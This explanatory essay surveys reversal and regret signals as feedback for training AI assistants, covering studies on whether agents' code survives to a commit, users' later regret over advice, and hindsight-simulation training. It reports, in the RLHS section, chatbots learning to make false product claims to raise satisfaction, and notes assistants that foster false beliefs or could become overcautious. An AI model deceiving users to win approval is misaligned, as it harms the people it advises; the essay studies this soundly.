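Coding agents can write whole features at once, so researchers often check what remains when the developer makes a commit, which saves a set of changes to the project's history. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) studied almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had chosen to publish their logs, and found that 59.4% of the code the agents wrote reached a commit. Users deleted about 30%, and the agents or users rewrote most of the rest. In an earlier release with about 6,000 sessions, only 44% of the agents' code reached a commit, so the result depends heavily on which sessions the sample includes.

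In "vibe coding" sessions, where the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code, 65.0% of its output reached a commit, compared with 55.9% when people wrote some of the code themselves. Baumann and colleagues warn that the agent may have done better work in these sessions, or users may have checked it less.

Their security results support the second explanation. An automatic scanner found that vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, about three times the 0.15 in commits that people and agents wrote together. The projects may have differed in other ways, so this does not prove that less checking caused the difference. But an agent rewarded only for code that persists would get more reward in the sessions that produced the least secure code. It could also get more reward from working with inexperienced programmers, who may keep code that an expert would replace.

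Developers also need access to the files, because a record of the conversation omits many edits. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 sessions for problems that led a developer to object or to correct the agent. Their method could not detect cases where the developer silently discarded the work or fixed the code by hand. They found 16,118 problems, and the conversation showed a resolution for only about 9% of them. Some of the others may have ended with an edit outside the chat.

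### AI-written and human-written code compared

Once a project accepts an agent's code, other people's work affects how long it lasts. Concern about short-lived code grew after the analytics company GitClear examined about 153 million lines changed from 2020 to 2023. It reported that, as AI assistants spread, developers were reverting or updating a growing share of code within two weeks of writing it. The trend covered all code, so it did not show whether AI had written the lines that developers were changing.

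Two later studies followed individual lines of code. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked 648,959 lines in 215 open-source projects until the end of 2025. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked lines in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026.

| Lines changed or deleted | Study | AI-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 14 days | Rahman and colleagues | 8.3% (mainly Copilot and Codex), 12.0% (Devin) | 9.6% |
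| By the end of 2025 | Rahman and colleagues | 28.0% | 34.5% |
| By the end of May 2026 | Xia and Miller | 24.2% | 34.4% |
| By a bug fix within 180 days | Xia and Miller | 4.0% | 2.7% |

These percentages do not account for differences between projects, and in Xia and Miller's data the AI-written lines were also newer on average, so they had had less time to change. Both studies therefore estimated a hazard ratio, which compares how likely AI-written and human-written lines in the same project are to change at any given moment. A ratio below 1 means the AI-written lines last longer. Rahman and colleagues obtained 0.83, a statistically significant difference. Xia and Miller obtained 1.11, with a confidence interval of 0.85 to 1.45, so their data are consistent with a difference in either direction.

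The studies give little support to the idea that AI-written code is disposable. However, Xia and Miller found that it received bug fixes and other corrections at a 49% higher rate than human-written code, a difference that did not appear in the overall comparison. The estimated rate of reverts, the closest equivalent of an undo, was 42% higher for AI-written code. The confidence interval around that ratio of 1.42 ran from 0.57 to 3.54, so it is not clear whether developers revert AI-written code more or less often.

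The results also depend on how researchers count. Rahman and colleagues give an example with 100 pull requests, or proposed sets of changes to a project. One adds 10,000 lines, all reformatted a week later, and each of the other 99 adds ten lines that never change. The share of code that changed is 91% if every line counts equally, but 1% if every pull request does. Their finding that AI-written code lasted longer was statistically significant only when they gave every pull request equal weight.

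A follow-up, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), analysed the same code in 88 ways. For agents that work under a developer's supervision, the choice of method generally affected the size of the difference but not its direction. For Devin, which works more independently, 15 of 22 analyses across projects found that developers changed its code sooner than human code. Once the researchers accounted for lines in the same project tending to change together, only 3 still found this, no more than when they shuffled the labels at random.

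### Other reasons code disappears

Developers often change or delete good code. They reorganise it without changing what it does (refactoring), and they replace working features when plans change. Xia and Miller classify bug fixes, security fixes and reverts as corrections, separate from changes such as new features, refactoring, formatting and software updates. An assistant penalised in training whenever its code disappeared would receive the same penalty for all these kinds of change.

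Code that seems to have been deleted has sometimes only moved. Gurov (2026), in *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, followed 32.5 million lines in 120 TypeScript projects. Counting moved and rewritten lines as dead reduced a line's median life from 3.0 years to 1.3. Projects also store code that other programs generate, and updating it can replace thousands of lines at once. When Rahman and colleagues included generated and third-party files and counted every line equally, the share of human-written lines that changed rose from 30.1% to 50.3%. The share for AI-written lines stayed about the same, because few of them were in such files.

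How long code persists can be a misleading measure of its quality when a project is abandoned. Deleting the project removes good code along with bad. Leaving it online untouched preserves both indefinitely, so a training system that rewarded persistence would treat errors in a project nobody uses as successes.

Agents can also remove AI-written code without a person deciding that they should. Xia and Miller found that agents made nearly half of the commits that changed or deleted AI-written lines, weighted by the number of lines. The user may have asked for the replacement or may not have noticed it, and only a replacement the user asked for would be a reversal signal.

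A bug fix or an explained revert is a better basis for a negative label than the disappearance of code, but it first has to be identified. In their follow-up, Rahman and colleagues found that language models agreed with human readers about the purpose of a commit roughly as well as two people agreed with each other. Keyword rules did much worse. For example, the keyword "auth", meant to find security work, also matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add to their commits.

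Cursor has reported how often its Composer agent's edits remain in the code. They remained 2.28% more often after live training, according to Jackson and colleagues. It is hard to say how much of that increase reflects better code, without knowing why users removed the other edits.

### Checkpoints and rewinds

Coding agents other than Claude Code also save checkpoints, but what a rewind undoes depends on the product. Restoring a checkpoint in Kiro returns both the files and the conversation to an earlier point. In Kiro's command-line version, the "/rewind" command starts a new conversation from an earlier turn and leaves the files unchanged. A rollback in Replit, which also hosts projects, can restore the contents of a database as well, so someone could use it to recover deleted customer records while having no objection to the code.

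According to Anthropic, restoring files in Claude Code does not undo changes made through shell commands or edits made by subagents, the additional agents that the main agent starts to handle parts of a task. If the user then repairs those files by hand, the log will contain a rewind and some edits that seem unrelated to it, although both were responses to the same mistake.

There seem to be no published figures on how often people rewind or what share of rewinds follow a mistake. In SWE-chat, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and objected to its work in about 46%, but these figures do not include rewinds. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, an agent that keeps its last 50 file operations in memory for undoing. The paper says, without giving data, that users rarely need to undo more than the last dozen or so. If this is typical, users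 probably correct older mistakes with new requests or manual edits.

Product documentation lists possible reasons for going back, but not how common they are. Anthropic suggests using the rewind feature to try alternatives, recover from mistakes, or free space in the conversation by summarising a long debugging session. That session may have been successful, so developers who use rewinds as training feedback would need to separate summarising from restoring files.

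The user's actions after a rewind can help explain it. If they submit the same request again and commit the second version, the two attempts form a reasonable preference pair. If they rewrite the request first, the pair is unreliable because the second version had better instructions.

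## Regret that comes after the conversation

Someone who takes an assistant's advice about a job, an illness or a relationship usually learns how good it was after the conversation has ended. By then there may be nothing left to restore, whereas a programmer who rewinds an agent's work still has the old files. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing a personal issue with GPT-4o, 75% later reported following its advice. Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* says the researchers asked them two weeks after the conversation, and gives a figure of 60% for severe problems and high-stakes recommendations. The advice did not improve participants' well-being.

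### Outside the observation window

Suppose a user asks for help answering a hurtful message from their sister. The assistant writes a draft, the user replies "perfect, I'll send that", and the conversation ends. A month later, the user and their sister are no longer speaking, and the user regrets sending the reply. In the log, the draft looks like a success because the user accepted it at once and praised it.

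A developer could extend the observation window to a month or a year, but would still need a way to find out what happened. The user has little reason to return to the conversation to report it. The provider may also have deleted the conversation by then, since services such as Claude.ai keep ordinary chats for a limited period.

Surveys can reach people outside the product, but many don't reply. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, and contacted them again about a year later. Only 439 completed the second survey. Of those, 108 had stopped using chatbots, so no chatbot log could have included their later opinions. The researchers adjusted their results statistically because people who drop out may differ from those who stay.

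### Which answer to blame

Even a clear statement of regret may not identify what caused it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) notes that a failed job application may have many causes besides the assistant. The sister in the example may have been angry about something else.

Researchers in reinforcement learning call this the credit assignment problem, and it also arises within a single conversation. Suppose the assistant gave 80 answers. In the 20th, it described the sister as manipulative, which the user came to believe, and the 80th was the draft. If a developer divides the blame equally, each answer gets 1/80, so the answer about the sister gets no more blame than one that corrected a typo.

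A common alternative is discounting, which multiplies the blame by a number below 1 for each step back in time. With a discount of 0.95, the draft gets the full unit of blame and the 20th answer, 60 steps earlier, gets 0.95⁶⁰, or about 0.05. The assistant would learn to write a different message, but it would learn almost nothing about the risk of judging people after hearing one side of a quarrel.

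A language model can also look for the decisive step by reading what happened after it. In *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026), the model reads a description of what an AI agent observed at one step, what the agent did and everything that followed. It then suggests what the agent should do if it faces the same situation again. This method suits an agent whose whole task is recorded, but in the sister's case the most important events happened after the chat and were not recorded.

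Long delays can also leave less to learn from, even when the record is complete. *Decision-Sufficient State Representations* (2026) describes a model trained to rewrite an agent's notes repeatedly while keeping what the agent will need later. After ten or more rewrites, the typical difference in score between the best and worst candidate notes was less than half what it was in the first phase of the task, so the scores gave the model only a weak indication of which notes to prefer.

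### Users who came back to say so

Some people return to a conversation and say what happened. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. Claude models classified the conversations, so no researcher had to see an individual user's chat.

The study looked for conversations that could lead a user to believe something false, adopt moral judgements that were not their own, or act against their values. The researchers call this "disempowerment potential" and used a model to rate it as none, mild, moderate or severe. On a test set, over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose standard for a four-level scale.

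Severe cases were rare. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, they occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for moral judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up around 40% of all use. Programming tools provide some of the richest data on undo and reverts, but the regret in this study came mostly from parts of life where there is no undo function.

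The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had already happened. In 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million, users had acted on Claude's guidance and then said that they regretted it or that the action did not reflect their own judgement. Many had sent relatives, former partners or people they were dating messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write. The study's summaries, which give typical phrases instead of exact quotations, include "I regretted it instantly" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Some of these users had lost a relationship or made a conflict worse.

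Signs that users had adopted a false belief were more common, at 0.048% of conversations, or about 720. Some users came to believe in elaborate conspiracies against them and, as a result, ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or prepared public announcements. Most users in this group expressed continued belief and no regret, although some had lost money or damaged their health. A training system that relied on regret to detect harm would have treated their conversations as harmless.

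Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that these rates are probably too low, because their method could detect only regret that a user expressed in the same conversation. It would have missed the user in the earlier example if they had opened a new chat to complain, told a friend, or never connected the quarrel with the assistant's draft. The researchers found no users in the 1.5 million conversations who disowned a moral judgement they had taken from Claude, but they warn that people may take years to recognise such a change in themselves.

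### Approval before and after acting

Sharma and colleagues then examined how users had rated such conversations. They used a separate sample of about 564,000 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were positive. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for false beliefs, borrowed moral judgements or actions against the user's values all had higher approval rates.

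In conversations where the harm seemed to have happened, approval was substantially below average if users had acted against their values or adopted a moral judgement they later disowned. It remained above average if they had adopted a false belief.

This contrast arises partly from how the researchers defined the categories. Their classifier counted an action only if the user had taken it because of Claude and had expressed regret, resentment or a sense that it was not their own choice. The category therefore excludes people who were glad they sent a drafted message, and the study cannot show what share of senders had regrets. The definition of a false belief did not require regret, and some qualifying statements, such as thanking Claude for opening one's eyes, are ones a satisfied user would also make. The high approval of risky conversations in general is more informative, because the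 researchers rated the risk without requiring any particular reaction from the user afterwards.

The ratings do not prove that users preferred the risky answers. Each rating covered the whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. People who give ratings may also differ from those who don't.

A reward model might in principle correct for some of this. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial conversations that invited Claude to take over the user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and had the reward model choose among them. Giving it more answers to choose from did not substantially change the share of chosen answers that took over the user's judgement.

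In one of the conversations, a user had written a message asking a roommate to pay the bills on time but hesitated to send it. The reward model gave 1.03 to an answer that told the user to send it and 0.63 to one that made much the same argument but ended by asking what the user was afraid of. This preference wasn't obviously wrong. Some users would be grateful for the push and others would regret it, and we can't tell from the text of the two answers which kind of user this was.

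### Asking after the outcome

If people can't tell how advice will turn out, a developer could show them an outcome before asking for their opinion. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) developed Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, a training method based on this idea. A language model simulates the consequences, because waiting for real ones would be slow and sometimes harmful.

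The method depends on a distinction between two ways of valuing the same conversation. Let U be the total benefit to the user of everything that follows, with later benefits discounted. Then

foresight value = the average of U, given what the user believes after the conversation,

hindsight value = the average of U, given what a separate model of the world predicts.

Suppose a television is worth 1 to a customer if it has 8K resolution and −1 if it does not. A chatbot convinces the customer that there is a 95% chance it has 8K, so the foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. If the real chance is 10% and the world model estimates it correctly, the hindsight value is 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80. The chatbot can raise the foresight value just by being more persuasive, but to raise the hindsight value it has to help the customer choose a better television.

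Liang and colleagues tested this with chatbots that advised customers on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each conversation, the customer had one firm requirement and a choice of three options. The chatbot could see a table of each option's price and eight features, but the customer had to ask about them. The chatbots were two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer and simulated the outcome.

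The researchers measured what they call true utility. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase didn't meet their requirement scored −1. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price the customer paid. If two televisions with 8K resolution cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the more expensive one scored 0.77.

With immediate feedback, the simulated customer compared two conversations and chose the one with better service. As training went on, the chatbots learned to make false claims, and satisfaction rose while true utility fell. In one conversation, the chatbot told the customer that a $1,010 television was the cheapest with 8K resolution, although the table did not specify its resolution, and the customer bought it. A chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 television, the cheapest that met the requirement.

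The table shows results for Llama-2-7B in the shopping task. Both measures run from −1 to 1.

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Satisfaction rose and utility fell in the restaurant and course tasks too, and hindsight again improved utility.

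The researchers then had 200 people try the shopping chatbots. Half used one trained on immediate feedback, and the other half used one trained on hindsight. Participants asked about the products, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could then keep the product or return it, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

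| Result with human participants | Immediate feedback | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the outcome, so a developer who looked only at those ratings would have had no reason to choose the one that led to far fewer returns.

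Regret was unusually easy to observe in this study. Buyers learned within minutes whether the advice was right, returning an imaginary product cost them nothing, and there was only one adviser to blame. In the reversal formula, q was close to 1 and c was close to 0 for buyers only. Participants who bought nothing received no further information, so they could not find out whether they had passed up a suitable product.

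Buyers could also miss a better choice. In one simulated conversation, the customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $770 and $950, but the chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it, learned that it met the requirement, and saw nothing to regret, despite having overpaid by $180. Liang and colleagues attribute this failure to showing the customer only the chosen product's outcome. In a version that revealed all the relevant information, satisfaction matched utility more closely.

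### When the simulation is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that a simulated outcome can be useful feedback even when it is wrong, as long as the errors don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer. If a chatbot lies about a television's resolution, for example, the lie changes the customer's expectations but not the simulator's prediction of what will happen.

Suppose the simulator correctly predicts whether a television is suitable with probability a, and the customer gives a reward of 1 for a good outcome and −1 for a bad one. The average reward is then a − (1 − a), or 2a − 1, for recommending a suitable television and 1 − 2a for recommending an unsuitable one.

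| Accuracy of the simulator (a) | Reward for a suitable television | Reward for an unsuitable one |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| 70% | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | −0.4 | 0.4 |

Honest advice gets a higher reward on average than dishonest advice whenever the simulator is right more than half the time. Random errors shrink the difference, so training needs more examples, but it still favors honest advice. With immediate feedback, a convincing lie would get the same reward as the truth.

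The experiment supports this. In the shopping task, replacing the larger simulator with the chatbot's own, weaker model lowered true utility only slightly.

The last row of the table is a more serious problem for personal advice. A simulator that is accurate overall can still be wrong most of the time about one kind of situation. If it usually predicts that a blunt message will ease tension between relatives, training will reward blunt messages even when they tend to start quarrels, and running more simulations won't correct the error. Developers can check a simulator's predictions about televisions against a list of features, but they have no such list for how somebody's sister will react.

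The argument also fails if the conversation influences the simulator. Suppose the assistant has described the sister as manipulative. A simulator given that chat may predict that she will behave manipulatively, which would make the assistant's advice look wise. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt, but this is difficult when the conversation is the only source of information about the sister.

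Hindsight helps only if the person judging can recognise a bad outcome. A customer can check whether a television has 8K resolution, but someone who believes that their family is conspiring against them may interpret the family's distress as further proof, as many of the users in Sharma and colleagues' study might have done. Showing that person the consequences would not necessarily make their rating more accurate.

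Liang and colleagues also prove that longer hindsight brings people's choices closer to those they would make if they could see every consequence. If the discount is γ and the benefit at each step varies by at most w, ignoring everything after N steps changes the comparison between two conversations by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ w / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and w = 1, this limit is 9 when N is zero, about 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. But the proof assumes that people judge a long series of events as reliably as a short one, even though many events in a real year have nothing to do with the advice.

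### Good advice with a bad outcome

Later regret reflects information the user lacked during the conversation, but some of that information is only about luck. People find it hard to set such knowledge aside. Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, had people read about a 19th-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimate how likely each possible ending had been. Those who were told that the war had ended in a particular way rated that ending as more likely than other people did, even when it was not the true one. They were largely unaware that being told the ending had affected their judgement.

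Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, found that outcomes also change how people judge a decision. In one of their cases, a doctor decides to operate on a man with heart disease, knowing that 8% of patients die from the operation. Participants rated the doctor's reasoning as better when told that the patient had survived than when told that he had died, although the doctor knew the same things in both versions. Participants tended to say that outcomes should not affect such judgements, but outcomes still affected their ratings.

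The same thing could happen with an assistant's advice. Suppose a user asks whether to buy a $100 warranty for a new phone. The phone has a 5% chance of needing a $600 repair, so going without the warranty costs $30 on average. The user could afford the repair, and the assistant advises against the warranty. Three months later, the phone breaks. The user sincerely regrets not buying the warranty, but the advice was good, and the assistant should give it to the next person who asks.

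A developer could correct for luck by comparing regret rates over many users, but those rates can still mislead because people don't always feel regret in proportion to what a decision costs. As an invented example, suppose that everyone who declines a $100 phone warranty and then breaks their phone regrets declining it, while 2% of those who buy the warranty regret buying it, because most people soon forget the $100.

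| Advice | Average cost to the user | Users who regret it, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Don't buy the warranty | $30 | 50 |
| Buy the warranty | $100 | 20 |

An assistant trained to minimise later regret would recommend the warranty, at an average extra cost of $70 per user. Collecting more data would only make the developer more confident in the wrong advice. A user who badly wants to avoid a large bill might be right to pay the $70, but the regret rate does not distinguish that user from one who forgot about the cost.

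Liang and colleagues' tasks mostly avoided this problem because they involved very little luck. The chatbot could read the table that determined whether a product was suitable, so a bad outcome usually meant it had said something false or left something out. Hindsight is most useful in cases like this, where it exposes a mistake the assistant could have avoided at the time.

Sharma and colleagues also tried to separate regret from bad luck. They told their classifier to exclude users who had considered Claude's advice, made their own decision and been disappointed by the result. A developer could apply a similar rule to later feedback by asking users whether the advice was reasonable given what they and the assistant knew at the time. Baron and Hershey's results suggest that users would find it hard to answer without letting the outcome influence them.

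A reviewer who has not seen the outcome would avoid that bias, but might not notice a false statement by the assistant. *AdviSD* (2026), which trains one model to advise another AI system, tries to use hindsight without rewarding foresight the model could not have had. Its prompts tell the reviewing model that the later results were unavailable when the advice was given, and instruct it not to bring later facts into earlier advice. In the case of the phone, the reviewer could then criticise the assistant for getting the price of a repair wrong, but not for failing to predict that this phone would break.

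### Regret over not acting

The length of the observation window can also change which kind of advice seems worse. In *The Experience of Regret* (1995), Gilovich and Medvec argue that people regret their actions more in the short term and their failures to act more in the long term. Someone who writes to an estranged brother may regret the message the next morning, while someone who decides against writing may feel relieved at first and regret it ten years later.

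If a developer records regret for a week after a conversation, advice to act will tend to look worse than advice to wait. An assistant trained on that data could become too cautious about job changes, difficult conversations and medical appointments. Recording regret for ten years might reverse the bias, but the model would be obsolete long before the data were complete.

Regret over inaction is also less likely to appear in a log at any time. A person who sends a message and gets an angry reply has a specific event to complain about and may go back to the assistant for help with it, while a person who never sends the message has no such event. Sharma and colleagues' definition of a regretted action required the user to have done something, and Liang and colleagues gave no further information to participants who bought nothing. Both studies therefore provide more evidence about the harm of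 bad encouragement than about that of bad discouragement.

### Choices that people can change

Being able to reverse a decision may also affect how people feel about it. Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, studied photography students who had to choose which of their prints to keep. Only some could change their minds afterwards. The students expected this not to affect how much they liked their prints, but those who could change their minds liked theirs less.

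One possible reason is that people make the best of a choice once it is final, while the chance to change it keeps them thinking about the alternative. Similarly, if an assistant redesigned a user's website and offered to restore the old design at any time in the next month, the user might keep comparing the two versions and become less happy with the new one than if the change had been permanent.

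The reversal formula treats the harm of keeping an action (h) and the difficulty of reversing it (c) as separate quantities, but they may be linked. If Gilbert and Ebert's result applies to assistants, making an action easier to reverse could slightly increase the user's dissatisfaction with it. Users would then reverse more actions both because reversing is easier and because they are less satisfied, even though the quality of the assistant's work had not changed. The effect may be small or absent when an action has serious practical consequences. If an assistant deletes the wrong files, being unable to recover them is unlikely to make the user feel better about the deletion.

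People may still be better off with undo, despite this result. Gilbert and Ebert found that people prefer decisions they can change. They attribute this partly to people failing to predict their own satisfaction, but there are other good reasons to want decisions to be reversible. Making the choice final led students to like their prints more, but it did not improve the photographs. If a developer later compares users' satisfaction with two assistants, the comparison is fair only if users could reverse both assistants' actions equally easily.

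## Users and mistakes missing from the record

Collecting more reversal data averages out noise but not bias. Accidental undos are noise if they are equally likely whatever the assistant has done. If users notice some kinds of mistake much more often than others, the data are biased.

Suppose two assistants edit reports. The first makes mistakes in 10% of its edits, all easy to see, and users undo 90% of them. The second makes mistakes in 20% of its edits, but they are hard to spot in long tables and users undo only 10% of them. Users of both assistants also undo a further 3% of edits by accident or out of curiosity. The expected undo rates are 12% for the first assistant and 5% for the second, so the worse one looks better. With 100 edits from each, random variation of two or three percentage points would leave some doubt about which assistant has the lower undo rate. Collecting 10,000 edits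 from each would remove almost all of that doubt, but the worse assistant would still look better.

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, showed the same problem with search engines, whose users click mostly on results near the top of the page. They simulated clicks on search results that people had already rated for relevance. About a third of the clicks went to irrelevant results, and simulated users had only a 10% chance of looking at the tenth result. A ranking system trained on the raw clicks hardly improved as the number of clicks grew. One that corrected for position came close to a system trained on the human ratings, despite the mistaken clicks.

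Joachims and colleagues also prove that, after this correction and given enough data, random clicks don't change which ranking comes out best, as long as people who look at a result are more likely to click on it if it is relevant. But the proof also assumes that mistaken clicks are equally likely on every irrelevant result. False alarms in reversal data probably vary with the task, as in the earlier comparison of storytelling and tax questions, and more data won't remove the resulting bias.

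### Who notices mistakes

People who know a subject well are more likely to notice an assistant's mistakes, but they may leave no record of it. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) describes a study of people taking tests with an assistant's help. Experts mainly used the assistant to check their own knowledge, and were more likely to recognise and ignore its hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). Other users often failed to recognise them. A log could look the same in both cases, because users can ignore or believe a false statement without undoing, deleting or regenerating anything.

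Even experts miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos and then checked an AI judge's scores, in which the researchers had planted errors. They detected 29% of the two-point errors, 41% of the three-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. They rarely changed their own ratings in response to the AI judge, so a log of changed ratings would have contained little evidence of the errors they did notice.

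Inexperienced users can also be overrepresented in the data. *Not Everyone Wins with LLMs* (2025), which reviews research on programming with AI, reports that experts inspect data more deeply and check more of their assumptions, while less experienced users sometimes keep rewriting prompts without getting closer to a solution. One such user could regenerate responses a dozen times over a single difficulty. The review also found mixed evidence on who benefits from AI: some studies found an advantage for experienced programmers, some found no significant difference, and some found that AI made experts perform worse. Developers therefore can't assume that experts' reversals are always the right ones to learn from.

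It may be hard to tell which users are experts. In the test-taking study, novices' questions were longer and contained more jargon than experts', often because novices had copied them from the exam. A system that judged expertise from wording could mistake those novices for experts and give their reversals the wrong weight.

### Approving and interrupting agents

Users also change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions in Claude Code let it run without approving any of its actions about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this rose to over 40%. Interruptions also increased, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

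These findings are compatible because Claude Code asks for approval before each action by default. A new user can refuse a bad command before it runs, and then has nothing to interrupt. An experienced user who has turned off the approval step has to stop the command while it runs. A developer who counted only interruptions would record more dissatisfaction among experienced users, even if everyone objected to the same commands.

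The comparison also depends on whether interruptions are counted per turn or per action. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, found that a prompt led to about 5 actions in a typical novice session and 12 in an expert one. Expertise at a task is not the same as experience with Claude Code, but if new users' turns also had about 5 actions and experienced users' had 12, experienced users would interrupt less often per action, once every 133 actions compared with once every 100 for new users.

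Many interruptions are not rejections. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 of them. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and in another 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. But 7% of interruptions came from users who already had enough help, another 7% from users who wanted to take the next step themselves, and 5% from users who had changed their requirements. Training that penalized every interruption would penalize the agent for these too.

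Experienced users also supply far more of the data. A typical session has about four turns, so someone who gives up after 10 sessions contributes about 40 turns and, at the 5% rate, two interruptions. Someone who reaches 750 sessions contributes about 3,000 turns and between 150 and 270 interruptions. If training weights every interruption equally, the second person counts at least 75 times as much as the first. A developer could limit each person's influence, but would have to do so while the data is still linked to user IDs. According to Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, the company separates chats and coding sessions from user IDs before using them to improve Claude.

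### Users who leave

Some users give up instead of reversing anything. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, novices abandoned 19% of the sessions that ran into trouble, such as a failed test or a frustrated user, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. A session counted as abandoned if it had failed and Claude had written no lines of code, so the user had no code to revert.

The comparison adjusted for the type and value of the task, its subject, the month and whether the user worked in software. However, Claude rated each user's expertise from the transcript, partly by whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round, so users who objected to a mistake were more likely to count as experts than those who left quietly. This may exaggerate the difference between the groups, but the abandoned sessions are missing from reversal data whether the users were experts or novices.

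Users who give feedback may be happier or unhappier than those who don't, and a developer can't safely assume which. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018) studied customer service chats with human agents and found that 84% of sessions had no rating. In the rated sessions, 45% of customers said they were very satisfied and 14% said they were very dissatisfied. But Morandi and Viswanathan argue in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) that people give feedback on AI systems far more often when something has gone wrong. They cite a deployment, documented in their own earlier filing, where estimated quality was 34% based on raw feedback and 83% after correction.

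### The same output behind a different button

The design of a product can change how people respond to identical output. Joachims and colleagues tested this on a live search engine for scientific articles. For seven days, they swapped the top result with one chosen at random from the first 21 positions and compared how often people clicked on the moved result in each position. They estimated that people were only about 12% as likely to click on a result in the lowest positions as on the same result at the top.

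Nobody seems to have published a similar experiment on how moving an assistant's undo button changes the number of reversals. The effect could be large under the reversal formula. With β at 3, reducing the reversal cost c from 1 to 0.2 would raise the reversal rate for the awkward heading in the earlier example from 16% to 64%. If a desktop program had a keyboard shortcut for undo and its phone version hid undo in a menu, a developer who pooled the data from both might conclude that the assistant did worse work on the desktop.

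Researchers have done more experiments on how people come to rely on AI output. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) describes a study by Buçinca and colleagues in which people had to wait before seeing an AI's suggestions. The delay led them to think more analytically and reduced over-reliance. The paper also describes a technique that required users to hold down the send button for a few seconds if their prompt was short. In a chat assistant, this would make it harder to send a complaint such as "wrong", and some users might not bother.

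An extra step can also reduce how often people look at an AI's answer. In *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024), participants who had to get past an added step before seeing a model's prediction chose to see it less often. But the researchers added the step only on topics where the participant was better than the model, so they may have been less interested in its answer anyway. Labels may have less effect than delays. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study with 32 participants, found that reviewers took longer over code labelled as AI-generated but gave it the same scrutiny as unlabelled code.

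An experiment can avoid unequal groups by assigning the interface at random and keeping the output fixed. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) did this with eight AI suggestions for improving students' proposals, four sound and four flawed. One group of 65 students had to accept or reject each suggestion and briefly explain why, while another 65 only had to accept or reject it. Any difference in rejections between the groups, beyond chance, must come from the requirement to explain. Students in a third condition could accept or reject all the suggestions at once, as most commercial writing tools allow. A developer who treated "accept all" as approval of each suggestion would get eight positive labels from one click, four of them for flawed advice.

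### Deleted chats and the right to erasure

A developer may be unable to learn from a deletion because the company has promised to erase the chat. The table summarises Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), as they apply to personal accounts.

| Assistant | What happens to a deleted chat | What may remain |
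|---|---|---|
| Claude | Anthropic erases it from storage within 30 days and does not use it to train future models | Its influence on models already trained or in training |
| ChatGPT | OpenAI schedules it for erasure within 30 days | Chats already de-identified and separated from the account, or needed for security or legal reasons |
| Gemini | Google removes it from the user's activity | Chats that human reviewers have seen, for up to three years |

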